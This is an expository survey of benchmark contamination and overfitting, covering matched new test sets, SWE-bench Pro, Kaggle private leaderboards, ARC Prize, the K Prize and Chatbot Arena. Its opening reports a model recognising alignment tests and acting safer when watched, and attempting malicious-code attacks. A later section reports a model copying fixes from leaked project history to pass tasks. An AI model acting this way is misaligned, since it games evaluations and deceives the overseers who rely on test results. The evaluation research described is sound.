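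A model that thinks someone is testing its *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, may hold back and look safer than it is. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in 2 percent of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so the true rate at which it recognized the test during the task could lie anywhere between the two figures.

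Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to recognise the alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently say that the models' values or judgement improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. Both may have contributed, and the attack rates alone are not enough to distinguish their effects.

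A low attack rate can also have other causes. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was that an attack would face practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. The two models have the same score in the table, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier.

One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a testing set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from records of real use. The result covers only the models and scenarios AISI tried, and a later model might notice clues that the tested models missed. Realism can also be dangerous. Internet access made AISI's July test more like real work but also let the model reach real people, and AISI no longer enables it by default.

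Järviniemi and colleagues advise that, until tests are harder to recognise, evaluators should take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated.

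## Comparing public tests with newly written ones

To plant a leak, researchers need control over a model's training, which outsiders don't have with commercial models. Outsiders can instead write new test items, called a *matched new test set*, and see whether the same models do worse on them than on the published ones. They follow the original method as closely as they can, with the same kinds of source, instructions for writers and quality checks.

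If a model scores 85 percent on the public items and 80 percent on the new ones, it may have memorised some of the public items. But the new items might also be harder, or the difference might be due to chance.

### How many new items it takes

Statistics can deal with luck. A score of p on n items has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of two separate scores add up. The gap between a public score p₁ and a new score p₂ therefore has a 95 percent margin of error of

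1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

If a model scores 85 percent on 1,000 public items and 80 percent on 1,000 new ones, the gap is 5 ± 3.3 points, which luck is unlikely to explain. With only 100 new items, the gap is 5 ± 8.1 points. The model might really be anywhere from 13 points worse on new items to 3 points better, so the comparison can't show which set it does better on. More public items would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller set. Even an unlimited number of them would leave a margin of 7.8 points.

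About 310 new items would reduce the margin to 5 points, but a real gap of 5 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, researchers need about 840 new items, and many hidden sets are much smaller.

Some sets also provide less information than their size suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models handle simple requests, has 432 private prompts, made up of 108 originals and three variants of each. If a model that solves one version of a prompt nearly always solves the other three, the set provides little more information than 108 separate prompts would.

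### ImageNet and GSM1k

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image models to ImageNet's public test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, one of the original sources, and paid workers to check them in much the same way as the original images. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original test images.

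The ranking of the models barely changed on the new images, and each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. If years of tuning had caused the fall, recent improvements on the old images should have mostly disappeared on the new ones.

Harder images were a better explanation. The researchers measured how many workers agreed that an image showed its category, and matched the old and new images on that measure. When they instead picked the new images that workers recognised most often, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later identified a flaw in the matching. Each image had only a few ratings, so some new images had looked easier than they were. Correcting for this explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall.

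The best-known comparison for language models uses GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitates GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write the problems without help from a language model, and matched the two sets on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how well people did. Several model families, notably Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, with drops of up to 8 points, while the strongest models' scores barely fell.

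Sets of this size give a margin of error of about 3 points, so a fall of 8 points is clear, but one of 1 or 2 points could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also found that models with larger falls tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems, which suggests that some models had partly memorised them. The relationship was moderate, so memorisation probably doesn't fully explain the falls.

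A small fall in score on new items doesn't prove that a strong model's training data were clean. Suppose a model has memorised a fraction m of the public items and can solve a fraction p of all items without memorisation. Memorising helps only on items it would otherwise have missed, so the expected gap is m(1 − p). If the model has memorised 20 percent of the public items, the gap is 14 points when p is 30 percent, 4 points when p is 80 percent and 1 point when p is 95 percent. The strongest models may have seen as many GSM8K problems as the others but gained less from them.

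### What else can cause a gap

| Explanation | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Memorised items | Largest fall among models that saw the items; none among models trained before their publication |
| Harder new items | All models fall, and the ranking stays much the same |
| Changed subject matter | Models fall by different amounts, depending on their strengths |
| Training to the task | No fall if the new items closely match the old; some fall if they differ from what the developer practised |

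Older models can serve as a control. A model that finished training before the public items appeared can't have memorised them, so the drop in its score from the public items to the new ones measures how much harder the new items are for it. If that model drops by 4 points and a newer one by 9, only the extra 5 points might come from memorisation. With 1,000 items in each set and a margin of error of about 3.3 points on each drop, the difference between the two drops has a margin of up to about 4.7, so a 5-point difference would be barely detectable even with sets this large.

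The control also assumes that the new items are harder for both models by the same amount. A model that already solves nearly everything may lose almost no points on slightly harder items, while a weaker one loses several. A change of subject can also affect models unequally. If the new programming tasks use more JavaScript, models that are weak at JavaScript will show a larger drop, which could be mistaken for a sign that they had memorised more of the old tasks.

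In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) point out that it is hard to keep new items at the same difficulty. They suggest using a task whose items a program can generate endlessly by a fixed rule. Their example is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 82 percent of their tasks with ordinary English words and a shift of three places, but only 40 percent with a shift of six.

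Musawi and Lu attribute this difference to contamination, because a shift of three is the most common on the web. But the model could have done better from training on more examples of that shift, without having seen their particular texts. That would be closer to training to the task than to memorising items.

### SWE-bench Pro's three parts

The data company Scale AI designed its programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro partly to allow comparisons of this kind. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide its 1,865 tasks into three parts:

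| Part | Tasks | Source | Items | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Published | Published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Hidden | Not on the public leaderboards |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Hidden | Published |

The public projects have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from using the code as training data. But a licence doesn't block programs from collecting code on the open web.

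The held-out part mirrors the public one, and Scale reserved it for checking whether models had overfitted to the public tasks. It would make the best comparison, but Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, states that held-out results will not be published there. Outsiders can compare the public part only with the commercial one, which contains a different kind of software.

The next table shows the four models that Scale ran with the same *harness*, the software that gives an agent its tools, on both parts. The commercial scores come from *SWE-bench Pro* by Morph, a company that sells access to coding models. Morph copied them from Scale's leaderboard in September 2026. The last column combines Scale's margins for the two scores.

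| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The average fall is about 10 points, but the margins of error are too narrow. According to its project page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI calculates them from the number of tasks. This treats each task as independent, but the tasks come from a small number of codebases that vary greatly in difficulty. Deng and colleagues found that every model solved less than 10 percent of the tasks in some public projects, while some models solved more than half in others.

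If the average score varies between codebases with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 4.5 points for an average over 11 codebases and 3.5 for one over 18. The choice of codebases alone would then give the gap between the two averages a margin of error of about 11 points. The models could all have fallen by 10 points because Scale happened to buy harder codebases, even if none of them had memorised anything.

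Comparing how far each model fell is more informative, because all four took the same tasks. GPT-5.4 fell 10.9 points further than Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error of about 9.9 points if the errors in their gaps are independent. That difference looks significant, but it is the largest of six possible comparisons, and GPT-5.4 may be worse at the kind of software startups write. The table is also of little use for judging the latest models, because some of them, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, have no entry on Scale's leaderboards.

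Other published gaps are partly due to different test conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7 percent on the public part and 9.1 percent on the commercial part, a gap of 33.6 points. But the public run allowed up to 250 turns with no cost limit. When limited to 50 turns and $2, the model scored only 17.6 percent on the public tasks. The commercial run appears to have had the tighter limits too. If so, the gap under the same limits is 8.5 points, and the difference in limits accounts for about three quarters of the 33.6-point gap.

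Faulty tasks also make the comparison harder. OpenAI concluded in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, and then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing the public part of SWE-bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. In one, the instructions show a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test requires two.

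An agent could pass such a task by remembering the original project's code, but would fail it by following the instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one programmer's audit of the benchmark, describes a similar problem with tests that require the exact class names the original programmers used. It estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Memorisation could explain this, but some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and a model may guess from the surrounding code what an overly strict test requires.

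A model could also have looked up the solution. Morph describes a user's report that the test environments included each project's full history, including the correct fix. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this on 21 of 100 tasks when it ran in mini-swe-agent, the harness Scale used for the four models in the table. The harness's maintainers closed the report in March 2026, but Scale hasn't said which version it used.

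Nobody has published a similar audit of the commercial tasks. If fewer of them are broken, models should score higher there, which would hide some memorisation of the public tasks. The gap between public and commercial scores will overstate memorisation if more of the commercial tasks are broken. In September 2026 Scale released a new version of the public part with 642 validated tasks, so scores on it aren't directly comparable with the older public scores.

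### Public and private parts that agree

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a private set that Scale Labs describes as a way to measure overfitting periodically. The private set may help its owners notice overfitting, but no comparison of the two sets appears to be public, so it doesn't help readers judge a score on the public questions.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, compares its public and private items by estimating the ability of 47 model configurations separately from each set. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and the typical difference between them was smaller than the error in a single estimate. No model did unusually well on the public items.

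This is good evidence that no model gained a large advantage over the others from the public items, but weaker evidence against an advantage they all shared. Methods of this kind usually estimate an item's difficulty from how many models solve it. If every model had memorised the same public items, those items would look easy, and the ability estimates might still agree. The comparison also appeared in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so developers had had little time to train on the public items. Repeating it a year later would be a stronger test.

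*Humanity's First Exam* also reports a correlation of 0.97, but between the model rankings on its 112 public prompts and on the full set of 544. The full set includes the public prompts, which raises the correlation. Within each category and difficulty level, the researchers chose to publish the prompts that best separated 26 model configurations. This makes the public sample informative, but the same prompts may not separate later models as well. A future gap between the public and full-set rankings could therefore come from how the public prompts were selected.

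MLCommons avoided this problem in AILuminate by drawing both sets at random from one pool, so only chance could make one set harder than the other. Researchers who write new items years after the original test can't do this, because the original pool no longer exists.

### Training every model on the task

Training a model for the kind of task a test uses can raise its scores on public and hidden items together, so that comparing the two sets shows no gap. Spiesberger and colleagues saw scores rise together in this way with MuSR.

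In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of training on a test's task without knowing what developers had done. They gave every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. A model already trained on the task should gain little, while one that wasn't should catch up.

One study tested more than 50 open models on MMLU and GSM8K. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones, and their lead on GSM8K was more than twice as large. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 worked math problems for GSM8K.

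The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The remaining differences in score came mainly from computing power, since models trained with more of it still scored higher. The newer models' lead had apparently come from practice at the kind of task in the test, rather than from turning computing power into general ability more effectively.

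Two further experiments support this reading. Fine-tuning only some of the older models produced a gap like the original one. The researchers also rewrote questions from two other benchmarks, on which newer models had no clear lead, in MMLU's format, with lettered options. The newer models then outperformed the older ones, which suggests that they were better at the format.

None of this shows that the developers cheated, since practice can also bring real skill. The adjusted scores show which model would do best if all had been prepared equally. That matters to a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work, but someone who will use the model without further training may care more about the original score.

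The method also requires researchers to fine-tune every model they compare, which is straightforward only when the weights can be downloaded. Some developers of commercial models offer fine-tuning as a service, but outsiders then have less control over the training and can't check how it works. For most leading models, a new hidden test can therefore show that a high score didn't come from memorised items, but not how much of it came from practice for that kind of test.

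## Records of Kaggle and other competitions with private leaderboards

A newly written test set may be harder than the one it imitates. Prediction contests on Kaggle usually avoid this problem because they score every entry on two hidden sets from the same pool. Entrants see their scores on one set throughout the contest and on the other only after it ends. A gap between the two scores can therefore show how much entrants gained from the feedback.

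### How Kaggle scores a contest

The organiser of a contest, such as a company or a hospital, supplies training data with answers and test data without them. Kaggle divides the test items into a public and a private part, normally at random, and doesn't tell entrants which items are in which. Entrants submit predictions for every test item. Kaggle scores each submission on both parts but shows only the public score. The public leaderboard ranks each team by its best public score.

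Kaggle limits how many entries a team can submit each day. Before the contest closes, each team chooses usually two entries for the final ranking. After the contest closes, Kaggle reveals the private scores, which decide who wins.

Kaggle teams choose their final entries without seeing any private scores, so they can't pick their luckiest one. The rival site DrivenData instead ranks each team by the best private score among all its entries. Users object in a DrivenData forum thread, *Submission, which submission do you take as a final score*, that this rewards teams for submitting many versions of one model. If a team submits 100 unrelated models, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and the private part has 1,000 items, the best private score will average about 83 percent, even though the team never saw a private score. Entries from one team usually resemble each other, so the real gain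 would be smaller.

Kaggle hides the answers to both the public and private parts of the test set, so comparing scores on the two parts tests the effect of feedback, not of concealment. If a team fits its model to the returned scores, its public score should be higher than its private one. If the answers to the whole test set leaked, both scores would rise, so comparing them would not reveal the leak.

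Entrants can usually study the test inputs, but in some competitions Kaggle hides those too. In these "code competitions", entrants submit programs instead of predictions, and Kaggle runs them on computers without network access, much as NIST does with face recognition software. According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, Kaggle publishes only a few examples and substitutes the real test set when a program runs.

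### A comparison of 120 contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, in which a model sorts items into categories. Each contest had at least 1,000 entries. In 34 of them, the score was the percentage of correct answers.

The researchers studied those 34 most closely. They first plotted every entry's public score against its private score. In 33 contests the two scores were close to equal, and entries that did better on the public items also did better on the private ones. They then looked at only the top tenth of entries, whose teams had probably made the most use of feedback. The table shows the four contests with the most entries.

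| Contest | Entries | Public items | Private items | Gap among the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Little or none |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public scores about 1 point higher |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private scores about 1 point higher |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Little or none |

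Finally, they calculated how often a gap of the observed size would arise if an entry's mistakes were split at random between the two parts. In most of these contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. The least likely gaps were among the top tenth of entries, and the gaps among teams' first entries were closest to chance, which is the pattern overfitting would produce. But with test sets this large, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Many entries also used the same standard software, so they tended to make the same mistakes and have similar gaps.

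In most contests, the gap between public and private scores, averaged over all entries, was within 2 points in either direction. In five contests, public scores were more than 2 points higher on average. In one of these, where robots had to recognise floor surfaces, the organisers had not split the items into comparable public and private parts. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three each had a public or private part with few items (90, 100 and 209).

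Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as overfitting from feedback, partly because the gap shrank among the very best entries, where overfitting should be worst. Luck could also have produced large gaps. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, a score on 100 items has a standard error of 4 points. Every entry is scored on the same 100 items, so an unusually hard set lowers all the private scores.

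The researchers found a similar pattern in the remaining 86 contests, which used other scoring rules. A few had large gaps, but Kaggle's pages suggested other explanations, such as a non-random split. The evidence is weaker here because the researchers could not calculate margins of error from Kaggle's data.

The study therefore found no contest in which feedback had clearly caused a large gap. But theory also predicts the most leakage with small test sets. If one team uses 100 entries for the majority-vote attack on yes/no items, the earlier formula gives an expected gain of 30 points with 90 public items, 6 points with 3,171 and 0.6 points with 249,344. No single team could have gained much this way in the largest contests, so the absence of a gap there doesn't contradict the theory. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

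### When the private items come from a later period

In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) report an average difference of 5 to 10 percent between public and private scores. They use a different measure from the earlier study, so this seemingly larger figure may not mean larger gaps. They divide each participant's change in score by the range of public scores in the contest. If public scores run from 50 to 90, a fall from 85 to 83 or a rise from 85 to 87 counts as 5 percent. The average therefore includes luck and differences in difficulty as well as overfitting.

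Some of the largest differences between public and private scores arose when the private scores used data from a later period. In a contest for the trading firm Optiver, entrants predicted closing prices for hundreds of stocks. Their public scores became nearly perfect, but their private scores, which used market data from after the deadline, improved only slightly.

In the M5 contest, entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart for 28 days. Many teams found that multiplying their forecasts by a number such as 1.02 or 1.05 raised their public scores. They expected sales to keep rising in June, as in earlier years. Sales didn't follow that pattern in June 2016, and some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the private leaderboard. Some teams that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

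A random split would probably have missed this mistake, because the multiplier would also have improved forecasts for private items from the same month. Random splits isolate the effect of feedback on particular items, but they can't show whether a model has adapted to conditions that later change, which anyone who plans to use the model also needs to know.

A large gap can also be mostly noise. Bönisch and Losaria cite a shortage of data as the cause of the gap in a contest on predicting a genetic marker from brain scans. The contest had only about 310 samples, and the entries did little better than random guesses.

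### Recovered answers and other leaks

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard*, the 2017 study of attacks on log loss, demonstrates an attack in a real contest on cervical cancer screening. The attacker worked out hidden answers from the returned scores and, without training a model, reached a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 in the first stage.

A private leaderboard on separate items stops anyone from winning with only the answers recovered from the public leaderboard, but those answers are still useful. Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out that an entrant could add them to the training data for a final entry, which helps most when data are scarce. An entrant could also use them to post an impossibly good public score and discourage rivals.

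Kaggle's staff describe many other leaks, none involving returned scores, in Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. In a contest to detect simulated alien signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files one category at a time and left the original timestamps on them, so entrants could tell the categories apart by timestamp. The simulated signals could also be detected by their numerical precision, which differed from that of the real background. In an earthquake contest, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data.

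The timestamps would have helped on both public and private items, so a private leaderboard wouldn't have exposed the problem. Sculley and colleagues argue that contests are still safer than ordinary benchmarks because thousands of entrants look for such clues and discuss them openly. They work for Kaggle, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but their list of failed precautions is more credible because it counts against their own product.

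### ARC Prize and its three sets

ARC Prize runs contests on puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the puzzles are grids of coloured squares. Anyone can practise on the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to score entries on the live leaderboard and to test commercial models, so its puzzles pass through the servers of those models' developers. The private set decides the final ranking, and entries run on it offline.

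Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for both live and final scores. In their technical report on the 2024 contest, the organisers estimated that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on those puzzles. They warned that each score could reveal something about the hidden puzzles and that overfitting was a real risk. For ARC-AGI-2, they made separate semi-private and private sets of 120 puzzles each instead of one hidden set.

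Random guessing is useless here because each puzzle has an enormous number of possible answers, but an entrant could use scores to learn about the hidden puzzles. Suppose a program solves 20 of them, and the entrant then changes it to answer wrongly whenever a grid has more than five colours. If the program now solves 14, six of the 20 it had solved have such grids. With enough submissions, the entrant could find out which kinds of puzzle to prepare for without seeing any of them.

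A lower score on a newer version does not prove that such leaks inflated the older one. ARC Prize gave one of its 2025 paper awards to CompressARC, a method that solves about 20 to 34 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4 percent in ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC learns only from the puzzle it is solving, so it can't have memorised the older puzzles. The newer ones are probably harder for it, although its designers may also have adjusted the method to suit the old ones.

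The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games that resemble video games. ARC Prize (2026) states that models can't memorise the games because the organisers keep a set of them hidden. However, developers can still train on similar games or learn from any scores they receive.

### The K Prize and a test that didn't exist yet

An organiser can also prevent leaks by collecting the test items after entries close. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, did this for the K Prize, a contest based on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. In *Konwinski Prize* (2024), he wrote that he had wondered how SWE-bench's leaderboard would change if its test items weren't public. The contest promised a million dollars to the first open-source system to solve more than 90 percent of the new tasks.

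*K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that 616 teams took part in the first round of the K Prize, which closed to entries on 12 March 2025. The organisers then froze the entries and spent about three months collecting newly reported software problems from GitHub, so no entrant could have trained on these problems or received a score on them before entries closed.

Brandom (2025) reported in *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* that the winner solved only 7.5 percent of the problems. For comparison, *AI Coding Challenge Results* gives the best SWE-bench scores at the time as 34 percent on the full benchmark and 75 percent on Verified, an easier selection of its tasks.

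Contamination may not be the only reason for this difference, because the conditions were very different. The K Prize allowed only models with downloadable weights, which had to run offline with limited computing power. The largest AI companies did not enter. SWE-bench's leaders could use proprietary models and much more computing power, and the July scores could include models released after the K Prize deadline. Progress was fast enough for those later releases to matter. When the contest began in December 2024, the top score on SWE-bench was 55 percent, according to Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*.

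The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. The best scores on SWE-bench's two versions were 41 points apart, more than the 26.5 points between the full version and the K Prize. Konwinski was unsure whether the K Prize gap came from contamination or the difficulty of collecting new problems.

A better test would be to run the winning K Prize entry on SWE-bench's public tasks under the same limits. Contamination would explain little of the gap if the entry solved about 8 percent of those too, but if it solved 40 percent, the likely reason would be contamination or easier tasks. OpenAI later found that models that had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training were more likely to pass them. Contamination therefore probably contributed to some public scores, but the finding doesn't show how much it contributed in July 2025.

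Contests outside programming can also use questions whose answers are not yet known. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest on predicting what proteins do, in which 1,625 teams received the sequences of proteins whose functions nobody had yet established in a laboratory. Months later, the organisers scored the predictions against newly published findings. The entrants had the test inputs from the start, but there was no answer key to steal. The long wait for a score makes this method impractical for a developer who wants to compare two versions of a model this week.

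### Why entrants overfit so little

Roelofs and colleagues found far less overfitting than an attacker could cause. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of that study, has worked on several explanations. As the theory section described, tests with many possible answers leak less information through each score, and careful analysts may, like the Ladder, ignore small improvements.

Another explanation is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80 and 81 percent, and the test has 10,000 items. If their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.56 points, so the worse model will sometimes score higher. If exactly one of them is right on only 5 percent of items, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points. A team that repeatedly keeps the higher-scoring model is then more likely to keep the more accurate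 one.

People also make poor use of old scores. The majority-vote attack accumulates small amounts of information by giving every past entry an equal vote, however old. A team that mostly reacts to its last few results can't do this. An automatic search that stores and uses every score would not have this limitation.

But using test scores to make ordinary choices may do little harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (van Gemert, 2026) examines choosing training settings by their effect on test scores. On two image-related benchmarks and three language tasks, this inflated scores, though often by a small amount compared with other sources of noise. In many cases, tuning on the test set selected the same model as tuning on a separate set would have. The ranking of models stayed nearly the same.

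Hardt makes a similar distinction between rankings and scores in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, to differ as much as possible from ImageNet except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their accuracy did not carry over. A benchmark with some overfitting can therefore still identify the better of two models, even if its scores are a poor guide to their accuracy elsewhere.

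### Developers with large budgets

Kaggle's record may make overfitting by AI developers look less likely than it is, because Kaggle's rules give entrants a reason to avoid it. An entrant who tunes too closely to the public items drops in the ranking, and may lose prize money, when the private scores come out. A developer that advertises a score on a public benchmark usually faces no private test afterward. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing test sets make results more reliable, but Kaggle's contests already combine such limits with a private final ranking, so the study can't show what would have happened without them.

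Language-model benchmarks are also much smaller than the largest Kaggle tests. By the bound for models chosen in advance, there is a 95 percent probability that the scores of all 35,247 models on the 249,344 public items in the voting contest would be within about 0.5 points of their true values. For 1,000 models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the margin is 8.5 points. A developer that runs a public benchmark on its own computers can test a thousand versions without permission and need not report the failures.

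AI agents can make such searches easier. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a machine-learning contest in which many entrants used agents to help test ideas. Many entries made small changes to existing top-scoring ones. When an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it. The organisers couldn't inspect every entry by hand, so they built an automatic system to help. The contest shows how quickly agents can spread methods that raise a score, even invalid ones, though this is a different problem from fitting a hidden test set by chance.

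Kaggle's older contests also tested models that learned mainly from the organisers' data. Sculley and colleagues found that every major language model they tried contained detailed information about Kaggle's standard test datasets. Repeating the 2019 comparison with these models on the old contests would therefore mix the effects of feedback and contamination, and a model trained on both the public and private items could show no gap between its public and private scores.

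Hardt is also less confident about rankings of language models than about those from the ImageNet period, partly because some developers train for the task more than others. Many leaderboards now also combine results from many tasks, and with some methods of combining them, adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest ones even if their answers stay the same.

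## Studies of live leaderboards and of those who run private ones

Kaggle makes teams choose their final entries before they see the private scores. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous pairs of answers, by contrast lets developers test unreleased models under code names, look at the scores, and then decide which model to release and list.

### The best of 27 variants

Users of Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so the site has no fixed test set to leak. Its operator, Arena, uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model to turn users' votes into scores. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their battles, which is 51.4 percent for a 10-point lead.

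Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models. They also collected battles from the live site between January and March 2025, in which they found 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from a university. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the site.

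Testing 27 variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good and every prompt is new. Suppose each variant gets 3,000 votes and would win half its battles in the long run. Its measured win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near an even match, one Arena point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate, so the score has a standard error of 6.3 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant's score will be about 13 points too high on average. The next table repeats this calculation for other cases.

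| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. The entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, about 20 points on each score, overlap. The gap is due to chance, but a developer who can discard the lower score still gains four places. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the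 versions.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Voting noise is too small to explain either figure. The best of 10 variants would gain 100 points only if the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the noise from 3,000 votes. The simulated variants must therefore differ in quality, and the gain depends on how much difference the researchers assumed.

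Arena made this objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It also simulated identical models using real voting data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table's figure is higher, at 14 points, perhaps because its calculation ignores ties, which make scores less noisy.

Arena also argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. If variants differ in quality, most of the gain from choosing the top scorer can be real. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and each variant received 3,000 votes, the best of 27 would appear about 24 points above average, and 17 of those points would be real. But a rival who tested only one variant would miss those 17 points, so the ranking would partly reflect how many attempts each company made. Arena replies that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity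 allows, under a policy Arena published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test several at once.

The part of the gain due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 from after it, half of the 13 points remains, and after 27,000 new votes a tenth remains. Counting only votes cast after the developer chooses would remove the bias immediately. Kaggle's private leaderboard works on the same principle.

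### Changes to Arena's rules

Arena first promised to change its rules in April 2025, when Meta listed an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said it would add the downloadable version to the site.

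After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, Arena announced further plans to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants and to mark the models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. A developer who stopped at 10 variants would avoid the label and could still expect to gain about 10 points by luck.

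Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at a time, for example to three. Publishing every score would let readers account for the number of attempts. The limit would help less, because a developer could test one batch after another.

Arena had defended its policy by pointing out that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of models and publish only the best result, which he considered the main problem. The rule prevents a company from advertising one model's score for another, but the company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

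### Who receives the prompts

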